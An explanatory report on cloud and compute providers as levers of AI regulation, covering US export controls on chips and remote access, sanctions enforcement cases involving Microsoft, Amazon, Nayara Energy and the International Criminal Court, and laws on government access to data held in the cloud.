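# Cloud and compute providers as points of AI regulation: security, government access to data, export controls and audits

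## What compute providers control and why governments look to them

A compute provider is a company that lets others use computing hardware it owns or operates. The term covers the large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud), younger firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, and data centre operators. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to the public can take just as many. Most organisations that train or serve large models rent the chips.

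Governments therefore see the companies that host AI as a convenient place to apply rules. Officials, mostly American, have asked these companies to identify their customers, refuse some of them, secure the equipment and the models stored on it, hand over data and open their records to inspection. Some of these duties are law, others are conditions of export licences, and several never got past a draft. The newest took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes it as a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

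### From the chip to the user

Suppose a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic built the model that answers. The bank's programmers may reach the model through a managed AI platform, a service on which a cloud company runs other firms' models and charges for their use. The platform runs on infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of processors, storage and networks on which a customer can run whatever software it likes. The servers may be in a data center owned by a landlord, who supplies floor space, electricity, cooling and locks. The processors come from a chip maker, most often Nvidia.

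One company can fill several of these roles, and Google fills all five. Contracts vary too, but the usual division of control looks like this:

| Layer | Hardware | Whose identity it knows | Encryption keys | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sells it | The direct buyer, who may be a server assembler | Keys that sign the chip's own software, none to customers' data | Future sales and support, but ordinarily not a chip it has sold |
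| Data-centre landlord | Building, power and cooling, sometimes the servers | The tenant | None, as a rule | Power and entry, for whole rooms at a time |
| IaaS provider | Servers, storage and networks, owned or leased | The account holder and whoever pays | Storage keys by default, though customers can keep their own | One customer's machines or account |
| Managed AI platform | Usually its own cloud's servers | The business that calls the model | Manages them, and handles prompts in readable form | One customer's access, or a whole model |
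| Model developer | Often none of its own | Its subscribers and direct business customers | Keys to its model and its users' data | A user's account, or a model on its own service |

A cloud provider can cut off a customer even when it can't read the customer's data. Customers can encrypt data in storage and in transit with keys the provider never sees. Data is harder to protect during processing, because an ordinary chip needs it unencrypted, and whoever runs the machine could in principle read it. Confidential computing uses hardware that isolates the data while the chip works on it. NVIDIA presents its H100, the data-centre chip against which AI computing is commonly measured, as the first AI accelerator with this feature. When a customer turns it on, the provider can't see the work even during processing. Encryption therefore interferes much less with a duty to refuse service than with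 a duty to understand what a customer is doing.

A cloud provider may also rent out computing power that it rents from another provider. Microsoft does this with some capacity from smaller AI clouds, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The smaller cloud's customer is then Microsoft, and the smaller cloud may never learn whose model runs on its chips. Ownership can also be shared. Data centre developers and outside investors jointly own some of the computing power attributed to technology companies, often through joint ventures. A law that put its duties on "the owner" of AI hardware could therefore apply to an investment vehicle that has never dealt with a user.

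On managed platforms, a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, and the developer may have no operational control over the machines, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the hardware Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models was up to roughly a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own rented fleet, and that about a tenth of Anthropic's computing went to such platforms in 2025. On these platforms, it is the cloud company that knows the business customers and can cut off their access.

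### Why a state would regulate the host

Many governments worried about dangerous models regulate the developers, but a developer may be abroad, hide behind a shell company, or be unknown to the authorities until the model is finished. Every large developer still needs chips, which are physical objects and hard to hide. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) base their case for regulation on this in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. It is also measurable, and a supplier can deny someone access to chips, which nobody can do with a published algorithm.

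Hosts already close accounts for unpaid bills and could close them for other reasons. To bill customers, they need to know which chips each one had and for how long, so they already hold much of the record a regulator would want. Heim and colleagues note that operators can also see internet traffic, and that a cluster serving the public needs a constant flow of it, while a cluster training a model typically uses data stored on site. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper, builds on such observations to propose that hosts act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

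Governments also have leverage over compute providers because large data centres are hard to move. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts at full load by NVIDIA's specifications, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a site housing them would need about 14 megawatts. An operator can't quickly move a facility of that size to another country, and the state where it is located can fine the operator, inspect the site or delay a permit. The United States also has leverage over operators abroad, because most of them want to keep buying American chips.

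Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the same qualities make regulating hosts risky. Usage records are more likely to leak when more people have access to them, and a government that can decide who may use compute could abuse that power. They also doubted that the method would work for small models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, needed under 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous system of that size would also cover a great deal of harmless work.

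### How few hosts there are, and who rents from them

Three American companies dominate the cloud infrastructure market by revenue. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates by Synergy Research Group that give Amazon 26 per cent of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Their combined share of 61 per cent was almost unchanged from 62 per cent a year earlier, although Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. Alibaba and Oracle had 4 per cent each. Total revenue for the quarter was $168 billion, up 55 per cent in a year. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI earlier in the year, and Anthropic, both of which also develop AI, entered the top ten for the first time.

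Those figures cover all cloud services, including many unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Meta has no cloud division, so this figure measures concentration of ownership and overstates the share held by the leading cloud providers. Purchasing is also concentrated. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosures that four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

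It is fairly clear how much of this hardware the leading developers rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates their computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it on paper.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nearly all rented |
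| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for a little under half of the total, so roughly half of the computing power at these five developers was rented. These estimates have wide uncertainty intervals, and rental arrangements have since changed. SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

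A worldwide split is harder to find. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the AI chips sold by then. It says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes sales of its own Gemini model to companies. Epoch AI is unsure how much capacity Amazon and Microsoft keep for themselves.

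A rule that makes compute providers check their customers adds outside scrutiny only when the provider and the developer are separate companies. OpenAI cannot train a large model without another company's machines, so the rule would have a second company check its work. Google DeepMind belongs to the same company that provides its compute, so Google would be checking its own work.

### The vocabulary of export control

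Much of the law on hosts grew out of US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Sending a controlled chip from Texas to Malaysia is an export. Sending it on from Malaysia to Vietnam is a reexport, and giving it to another company within Malaysia, or changing its use there, is an in-country transfer. Any of these may need a licence. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, and others case by case, with no presumed outcome. It can also approve a foreign site in advance as a validated end user (VEU), which can then receive controlled goods on stated conditions without a licence for each shipment.

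Many licence requirements depend on the item and its destination. An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for, and can require a licence for a chip that could otherwise ship without one. The most restricted destinations for advanced chips include Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. The restrictions also apply to a company located elsewhere if its ultimate parent, the firm at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered in one of these countries. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose. Some exporters had come to doubt this, but BIS confirmed it in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

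An engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia can use its chips over a network without taking possession of them. This is called remote access, and the terms for moving a chip don't cover it. Regulators first addressed it through the licensing of chip shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, opened case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. To keep out unauthorised remote users, it required the receiving site to run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it.

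### Two formulas

Regulators need a measure of how powerful a chip is, and another of how much computing somebody has done. For the first, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. A chip processes shorter numbers faster, and multiplying speed by bit length evens this out. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the standard H100. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, and is half as high without it, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts only the slower, "dense" speed, as defined in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 8-bit result is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the dense speed halves again,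 and 989.5 × 16 gives the same 15,832. At 64 bits the result is only 67 × 64 = 4,288, but BIS uses the highest result.

The official TPP formula has an extra factor of two because it counts each combined multiply-and-add step as two operations. Datasheet figures already include this doubling. The 2023 rule controlled any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some with at least 1,600 if they had enough performance for their silicon area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual values, according to the licensing instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

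The amount of computing done is a count of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers:

Compute used = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work actually achieves. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If 10,000 H100s train a model for 30 days with 16-bit numbers at an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, they perform about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP (10,000 chips × 2,592,000 seconds × 9.895 × 10^14 FLOP per second at dense 16-bit peak speed × 0.4). This is just over the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on a model. The same cluster would need about 292 days to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked.

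A host knows the number of chips and the hours from its own invoices, and can get the peak speed from the datasheet if it knows the precision. Utilisation depends on the customer's software. A month on the same chips costs the same at 20 per cent utilisation as at 40 per cent, but yields half the computing. The host can still calculate an upper limit on the computing used, without inspecting the customer's work, by assuming 100 per cent utilisation. In this example, the limit is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 16-bit training and twice that for 8-bit training, because the peak speed doubles.

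## From 2009: cloud hosting outside export controls but inside sanctions

For years a US cloud company could rent a Chinese customer time on chips that it could not have shipped to the same customer without a licence. This goes back to October 2008, when an applicant asked BIS whether selling computing power over the internet counted as exporting, and explained that the seller could not see which application a customer was running. BIS replied on 13 January 2009 that the service was outside its rules. Sanctions law did not have this gap, because the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can forbid Americans to provide services as well as ship products.

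### Three letters from BIS

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology (here, technical information such as plans and instructions). BIS (2009) reasoned that a company providing computing capacity ships or transmits none of these to the customer. The company does export something if it sends the customer controlled software, or non-public manuals or technical help.

Suppose a robotics firm in Shenzhen rents H100s in Virginia in early 2024. It logs in with a free open-source tool, uploads its own training program and data, runs the job for a month and downloads the finished model. The chips stay in Virginia. The customer supplied the program and the login tool is public, so the provider has transmitted nothing that the EAR cover.

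The finished model does leave the country, and BIS had addressed that too. An "exporter" is a person in the United States who has the authority to send an item abroad. The customer gets the main benefit of the download, but a customer in Shenzhen can't be the exporter because it isn't in the United States. The provider isn't the exporter either, unless it acts as the customer's agent. The provider didn't have to ask about the firm's nationality, although it would have needed a licence to ship one of those H100s to Shenzhen.

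BIS kept one exception for weapons. Americans need a licence for any service, including renting out computers, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, but a provider that can't see the customer's application will rarely have that awareness, and BIS did not tell providers to investigate.

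The 2009 letter also addressed an older rule on remote use. Under an exception called APP, BIS let companies export some powerful computers without individual licences, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, on site or over a network. The applicant pointed out that cloud software moves work to whichever machine is free, so nobody could tell whether a given user was using one of these computers. BIS agreed that the condition was impractical for cloud services and did not apply to them. That reasoning suits a pool of shared servers better than a modern AI cluster, where one customer may rent thousands of identified chips for months and the provider bills for each.

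Two more letters extended the first. *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, dated 11 January 2011 on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page, concerns the provider's own staff. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which can need a licence just as sending it to that person's home country would. A foreign network administrator at a cloud company may be able to see customers' controlled files, but BIS decided that the company needed no licence for this, again because it was not the exporter.

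The lawyer Clif Burns objected within weeks, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), that the argument was circular. The rules say "deemed" because a company that lets a foreign employee see controlled technology counts as an exporter without having exported anything in the ordinary sense. Burns also noticed that BIS had left out the customer, who might be liable for storing controlled files where foreign staff could read them. BIS gave customers a partial answer in 2016, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Sending unclassified technology to a foreign server is not an export if the sender uses end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard and does not intentionally store the technology in a D:5 country. It becomes an export when the sender gives a foreign person the password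 or key.

In the third letter, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that no software is exported when foreign customers use it online without downloading it, because they only send data to a US server and get processed data back. This held even for encryption software that foreign governments could not have downloaded without a licence. Latham & Watkins credit the letter with letting online software businesses grow without treating each customer's visit as a possible export.

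All three letters answered questions about specific facts, and BIS warned in the first that different facts might bring different obligations. Companies relied on the letters anyway because they had nothing else. As of 2013, BIS was the only main US export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS express power over remote access. BIS itself issued the November 2026 rule. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein interprets the rule as narrowing the 2009 position considerably without overturning it.

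### How sanctions reach a rented server

BIS closed its 2009 letter by noting that a provider might still need a licence from OFAC to serve certain places or people. OFAC's strongest measure is blocking, in which it adds a person or company to the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Americans must then freeze any of the listed party's property that they hold and stop dealing with that party. If OFAC listed the Shenzhen firm, the Virginia provider would have to close the account, regardless of what the firm was computing or whether any code had crossed a border.

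US restrictions on trade with whole countries also cover cloud services. OFAC permits Americans to supply Cuba with cloud services that support communication over the internet. In May 2024 it explained that these include virtual machines and infrastructure as a service, according to the commentary *OFAC cuba FAQ 785* (2024). Americans would not need this permission if renting servers to Cubans were already lawful.

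Providers comply mainly by screening, which means checking customers' names, addresses and other details against the lists, and rechecking whenever the lists change. Civil liability is strict, so a company can owe a penalty for serving a blocked person even if it did not know it was doing so, though not knowing can reduce the penalty.

Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not on OFAC's list. Stakes of 30 and 20 per cent held by two blocked persons are therefore enough. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a blocked person owns half of a holding company, the holding company is blocked, and so is any customer of which it owns half, although the blocked person has only a quarter of the economic interest in that customer. A company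 that a blocked person controls through a 49 per cent stake is not blocked under the rule, but OFAC advises caution with such companies.

OFAC has settled with two of the three largest cloud companies over failures of this kind. Neither case was mainly about rented servers.

| | Amazon, 8 July 2020 | Microsoft, 6 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | November 2011 to October 2018 | July 2012 to April 2019 |
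| Value of the transactions | About $269,000 | $12.1 million |
| Maximum penalty by law | $1.04 billion | $404.6 million |
| Paid to OFAC | $134,523 | $2,980,266 |

Amazon's case mostly concerned cheap retail goods. Its screening software failed to stop an order to "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the city nor the spelling. OFAC (2020) also found several hundred instances in which the software missed people on the sanctions list whose names and addresses were spelled correctly. Amazon also handled orders from people at Iranian embassies in other countries. It promised to improve its screening and tighten its blocking of internet addresses in sanctioned places.

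Microsoft's case is closer to cloud computing, since it involved activating and supporting software from servers in the United States and Ireland. Most of the 1,339 apparent violations involved blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea. According to OFAC (2023), Microsoft sold through resellers and often did not know who the final customer was. Its screening missed companies that were owned by blocked persons but not named by OFAC. It also missed names in Cyrillic and Chinese script, which many customers in Russia and China had used. After Microsoft turned away a subsidiary of the blocked Russian company Stroygazmontazh, some employees in its Russian business used a pseudonym to get the subsidiary's orders through. OFAC found no evidence that managers or staff in the US offices had known about this, and counted that in Microsoft's favour, but still penalised the company.

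The same conduct cost Microsoft a further $624,013 under the EAR, less a credit of $276,382 for the OFAC settlement. Customers had downloaded software and installed it on their own machines, and BIS had left such downloads within its rules in 2009.

### Limits on services to Russia, and hosts as targets

Sanctions can also forbid a category of service to a whole country. On 12 June 2024 OFAC banned the supply of certain IT and cloud services to anyone located in Russia, with effect from 12 September. According to OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), the ban covers IT consultancy and design, as well as IT support and cloud services for software that companies use to manage their business or to design and manufacture products. Americans may still serve Russian subsidiaries of US companies, help a foreign company wind down its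 Russian business, and provide services for software that the Commerce Department allows into Russia.

The ban covers only some cloud services. In its accompanying guidance, OFAC (2024) explains that a US company may not sell a Russian company an online subscription to resource-planning software, but may sell it one for electronic health records. Internet access, private network services and free email remain lawful. OFAC defines "cloud-based services" in terms of delivering software, so renting bare processors to a Russian company that runs its own software may fall outside this ban, provided the company is not itself subject to blocking sanctions.

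The EU restricted software earlier, in December 2023, when its twelfth sanctions package banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and companies established in Russia. The nineteenth package, in October 2025, added AI services and high-performance computing, so the ban now applies much more directly to renting AI hardware.

Governments have also put hosting companies themselves on sanctions lists, targeting "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia listed the Russian host Zservers for supplying the ransomware group LockBit. OFAC listed another Russian host, Aeza Group, that July. By November it had also listed Hypercore, a British company which it described as a front for Aeza, after Aeza tried to move its equipment under new names. Listing a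 host cuts it off from American suppliers, but they also have to recognise the host when it uses a new company name.

### Nayara Energy: an EU listing and an Indian court

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India. WorldECR (2025), a trade-controls publication, reported that the EU put the company on its sanctions list on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. That stake is just too small to trigger an ownership test like OFAC's, but Microsoft didn't need to work out who owned Nayara because the EU had named the company itself.

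Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams accounts and other services within days. Sources quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* put the suspension on 22 July, but Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* gives 28 July. Nayara moved to the Indian provider Rediff and sued in the Delhi High Court. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports that Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of EU law and keeping the company from its own data.

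Microsoft restored all services on 30 July, shortly before the hearing. *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), published by Rediff on that provider's own news site, reports that both companies confirmed this. The court closed the case, told Microsoft to deal with any further complaints and left Nayara free to return to court. Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favour, but the court did not have to rule on whether EU sanctions justified the suspension. Microsoft's legal reasoning is harder to judge because it had left earlier press questions unanswered.

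The German software company SAP withheld its services for longer, and the dispute led to a court order. Its Indian subsidiary blocked Nayara's technical support in July 2025 and was still doing so fourteen months later. On 21 September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP India to restore the services immediately, as Prashant Jha reports in *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*. The court found that the suspension was on its face a breach of contract, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). The order is only interim relief, Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026) reports, so SAP may still win at trial. Until then, SAP has to reconcile the EU's sanctions listing of Nayara with an Indian court order to serve it.

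### The International Criminal Court: from one user to the whole customer

President Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. OFAC sanctioned the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, the same month. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected after contact with the Court, but denied ever suspending services to the Court as a whole.

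Both accounts can be true, because OFAC had sanctioned the prosecutor but not the Court, and a provider can close one account inside an organisation. But the Court could see that a decision in Washington had disabled its prosecutor's email, and that sanctions on more of its staff would disable more accounts. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews, reports that by September 2026 the Court had decided to stop using all information systems from companies under US jurisdiction.

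Leaving American suppliers did not remove the risk. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court that same month. Other IT companies reportedly feared US sanctions too, although the Court itself was not yet on the list. Foreign companies that serve a blocked person can be blocked themselves, so a small host that needs American software, banks or chips may prefer to lose one customer.

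The United States imposed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court on 9 October 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cut off its resources and cripple "its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The Court called the measure an assault on the rule of law and said it would continue its work. Three of its judges were already suing to overturn the sanctions on them individually, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

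OFAC eased the sanctions on the same day with four general licences, which are standing permissions that anyone may use. One allows, for 180 days until early April 2027, transactions needed to keep the Court running. The State Department said this would give member countries time to address American objections, and Janet Anderson calls it a six-month ultimatum in *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). Another, General License 14, covers telecommunications and enterprise software, according to the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). It has no end date and lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the Court's software, according to a Dutch newspaper report that the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays in *媒體* (2026).

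Five weeks later, the Finnish newspaper Demokraatti nonetheless wrote in *Tutkijat* (2026) that the sanctions were seriously hampering the Court by blocking Microsoft's services. Given the licence, that is hard to accept as a description of the law, but it could still describe what happened, since a licence permits a company to provide a service without obliging it to. The licence has no end date, but OFAC can withdraw it, so the Court has reason to keep moving its systems.

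### Named targets and inferred ones

Sanctions are the obvious precedent for making cloud companies police access to AI chips. They show at least that a provider can find a customer's accounts and close them across borders within days, as Microsoft did with Nayara before restoring them. By the time of its 2023 settlement, Microsoft had also begun screening customers throughout the relationship, not only at a sale, and had updated its procedures for cutting off sanctioned customers' access.

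Identifying blocked customers is much harder, even when the government supplies their names. Microsoft served more than 100 blocked parties over seven years. It needed more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to reconstruct what had happened, and it later built an investigative team with 16 foreign languages. Many of the failures involved subsidiaries, resellers and spelling, where a list of names helps least. Both companies also reported themselves, so the settlements are little evidence of how often OFAC would catch a provider that didn't.

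AI rules rely more heavily on inference. The November 2026 BIS rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its head office, and no government publishes a list of all the companies it covers. A provider therefore has to trace the ownership of each large customer to the top, much as it does under OFAC's 50 per cent rule. Under the 2024 Russian ban, OFAC lets Americans serve a Russian company's subsidiary in a third country if nothing passes on to Russia, whereas the BIS rule treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary as Chinese wherever the work ends up. The BIS test is simpler here because the provider doesn't have to track where the output goes.

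Some sanctions depend on what happens after delivery. OFAC treats a service as going to Russia if a person there ultimately receives the benefit. An American consultant may therefore support software for a Russian company's subsidiary in a third country, but not if the parent's employees start using it and calling for help. Those calls would probably alert the consultant, whereas a provider that rents out processors gets no such sign when a customer starts training a military model. The applicant in 2008 had told BIS that the seller could not see what the customer was running.

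## Government demands for data held in the cloud, 2013 to 2026

A provider that can't see what a customer is computing may still hold the customer's files, and a government can order it to hand them over. Lawyers call this power lawful access. Legislators wrote the rules for emails and business records, and the rules don't treat trained AI models differently. A model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The general rules on stored data therefore determine which governments can get a copy from a provider.

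### The Dublin emails and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 US agents obtained a warrant for a Microsoft email account that they believed someone was using for drug trafficking. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, Microsoft found that it stored the account's emails only in Dublin, and it asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them. Although Microsoft could retrieve the emails from the United States, it argued that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not apply abroad, and that copying emails stored in Ireland was an act in Ireland. The government replied that the disclosure would happen in the United States, where Microsoft would hand the emails over. A magistrate and a district judge agreed with the government, but an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016.

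While the case was before the Supreme Court, the U.S. Congress passed the *CLOUD Act* (2018), which requires a provider to preserve or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Court closed the case on 17 April 2018 because the parties had nothing left to dispute. Investigators still need a judge's warrant, based on probable cause, to get the content of stored files.

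*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), a law review article co-written by Peter Swire, explains that the test is now who controls the data rather than where it is stored. A US warrant can reach a file in a foreign data centre if an American company can retrieve it. When a company's affiliate holds the data, American courts usually ask whether the company has a legal right to get it, and some ask only whether the company could get it in practice. A parent that can order its Irish subsidiary to copy a file would normally meet either test.

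When an American demand for content conflicts with another country's law, the provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or limit it under a special procedure. The procedure applies only if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is not a "US person" (which includes American companies) and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies if it has a data-access agreement with the United States and gives providers similar chances to object. Britain and Australia have such agreements. For other countries, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which American judges weigh a foreign state's interests against those of the United States.

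The agreements also help foreign police. American law generally forbids US providers to give customers' content to foreign governments, so the police have to go through the Justice Department, which can take months. Under an agreement, British police can send an order straight to a provider in California. The order must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a court or another independent authority. British police may not intentionally target Americans or anyone in the United States. An agreement can't require providers to be able to decrypt data. Because each order needs a specific target, a foreign AI regulator couldn't use one to ask for a list of everyone who had trained a large model.

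### Foreign intelligence and the wider definition of a provider

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, gave intelligence agencies an easier route. They could collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target and without suspecting the target of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government could then direct "electronic communication service providers" to help.

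That term already covered the big cloud companies. In 2023 an appeals court upheld a ruling that it did not cover one company, reportedly a data-centre operator. In April 2024 Congress expanded the term to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, but exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. A data-centre landlord usually doesn't hold the encryption keys to its tenants' data, but it has access to the server room, and that may be enough under the new wording. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of company in the court case. A later administration could drop that promise without asking Congress.

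Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, and the wider definition expired with it. Directives already in force continue until their expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so some hosts may have to keep helping until March 2027. Those hosts also keep their protection from lawsuits. A host can challenge a directive before the court, but if it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt. Once the directives expire, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

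Congress could still restore Section 702. One House bill would have extended it unchanged, while a Senate bill would repeal the expanded definition of a provider. A month after the lapse, lawmakers seemed in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

### European orders and two laws against disclosure

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation also applies regardless of where data is stored, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). The regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 and lets a judge in one member state send an order directly to a provider based or represented in another. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) lists cloud companies and hosting services among the providers covered.

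*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains how an order for data works. Suppose a French judge investigating a break-in at a hospital's computer system wants files from a server that the suspect rented. The judge's office sends a certificate to the provider's designated representative, perhaps in Dublin, and normally to the Irish authorities too. The provider ordinarily has 10 days to produce the files. The Irish authorities have the same 10 days to object, and the provider waits for them. If someone's life is in danger, the provider must produce the files within 8 hours without waiting for the authorities, who have 96 hours to object to their use. The judge can also order the provider to preserve files for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

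A public prosecutor can order subscriber details without a judge. An order for content or traffic data needs a judge's approval and must concern a more serious offence, in most cases one that carries at least three years in prison. The provider may object that an order is incomplete. It may also object that complying would break another country's law, and a court then weighs the two countries' interests. The provider sees only the certificate and not the order behind it, so deeper faults are harder for it to find. A provider that refuses without good reason can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

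These orders are for criminal cases only, so an AI regulator couldn't use them for routine checks on training runs. According to Clifford Chance, providers have no new duty to retain data, except to preserve specific files when a judge or prosecutor orders it. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other countries on the day the regulation began to apply. Salgado and colleagues warned that some judges might not know where to send an order. American law may still stop a US provider from handing over content, since the EU and the United States were still negotiating an agreement in the summer of 2026.

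The EU restricts what providers may disclose to foreign judges, while ordering them to disclose data to its own. Article 32 of the Data Act has applied since September 2025 to non-personal data in the EU, which will usually include a company's model weights. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational steps to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign court order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without one, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate, and lets a court review the provider's objections and consider interests that EU law protects. Even then, the provider must hand over the minimum and normally tell the customer first. Article 32 therefore delays and narrows an American warrant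 but doesn't always block it.

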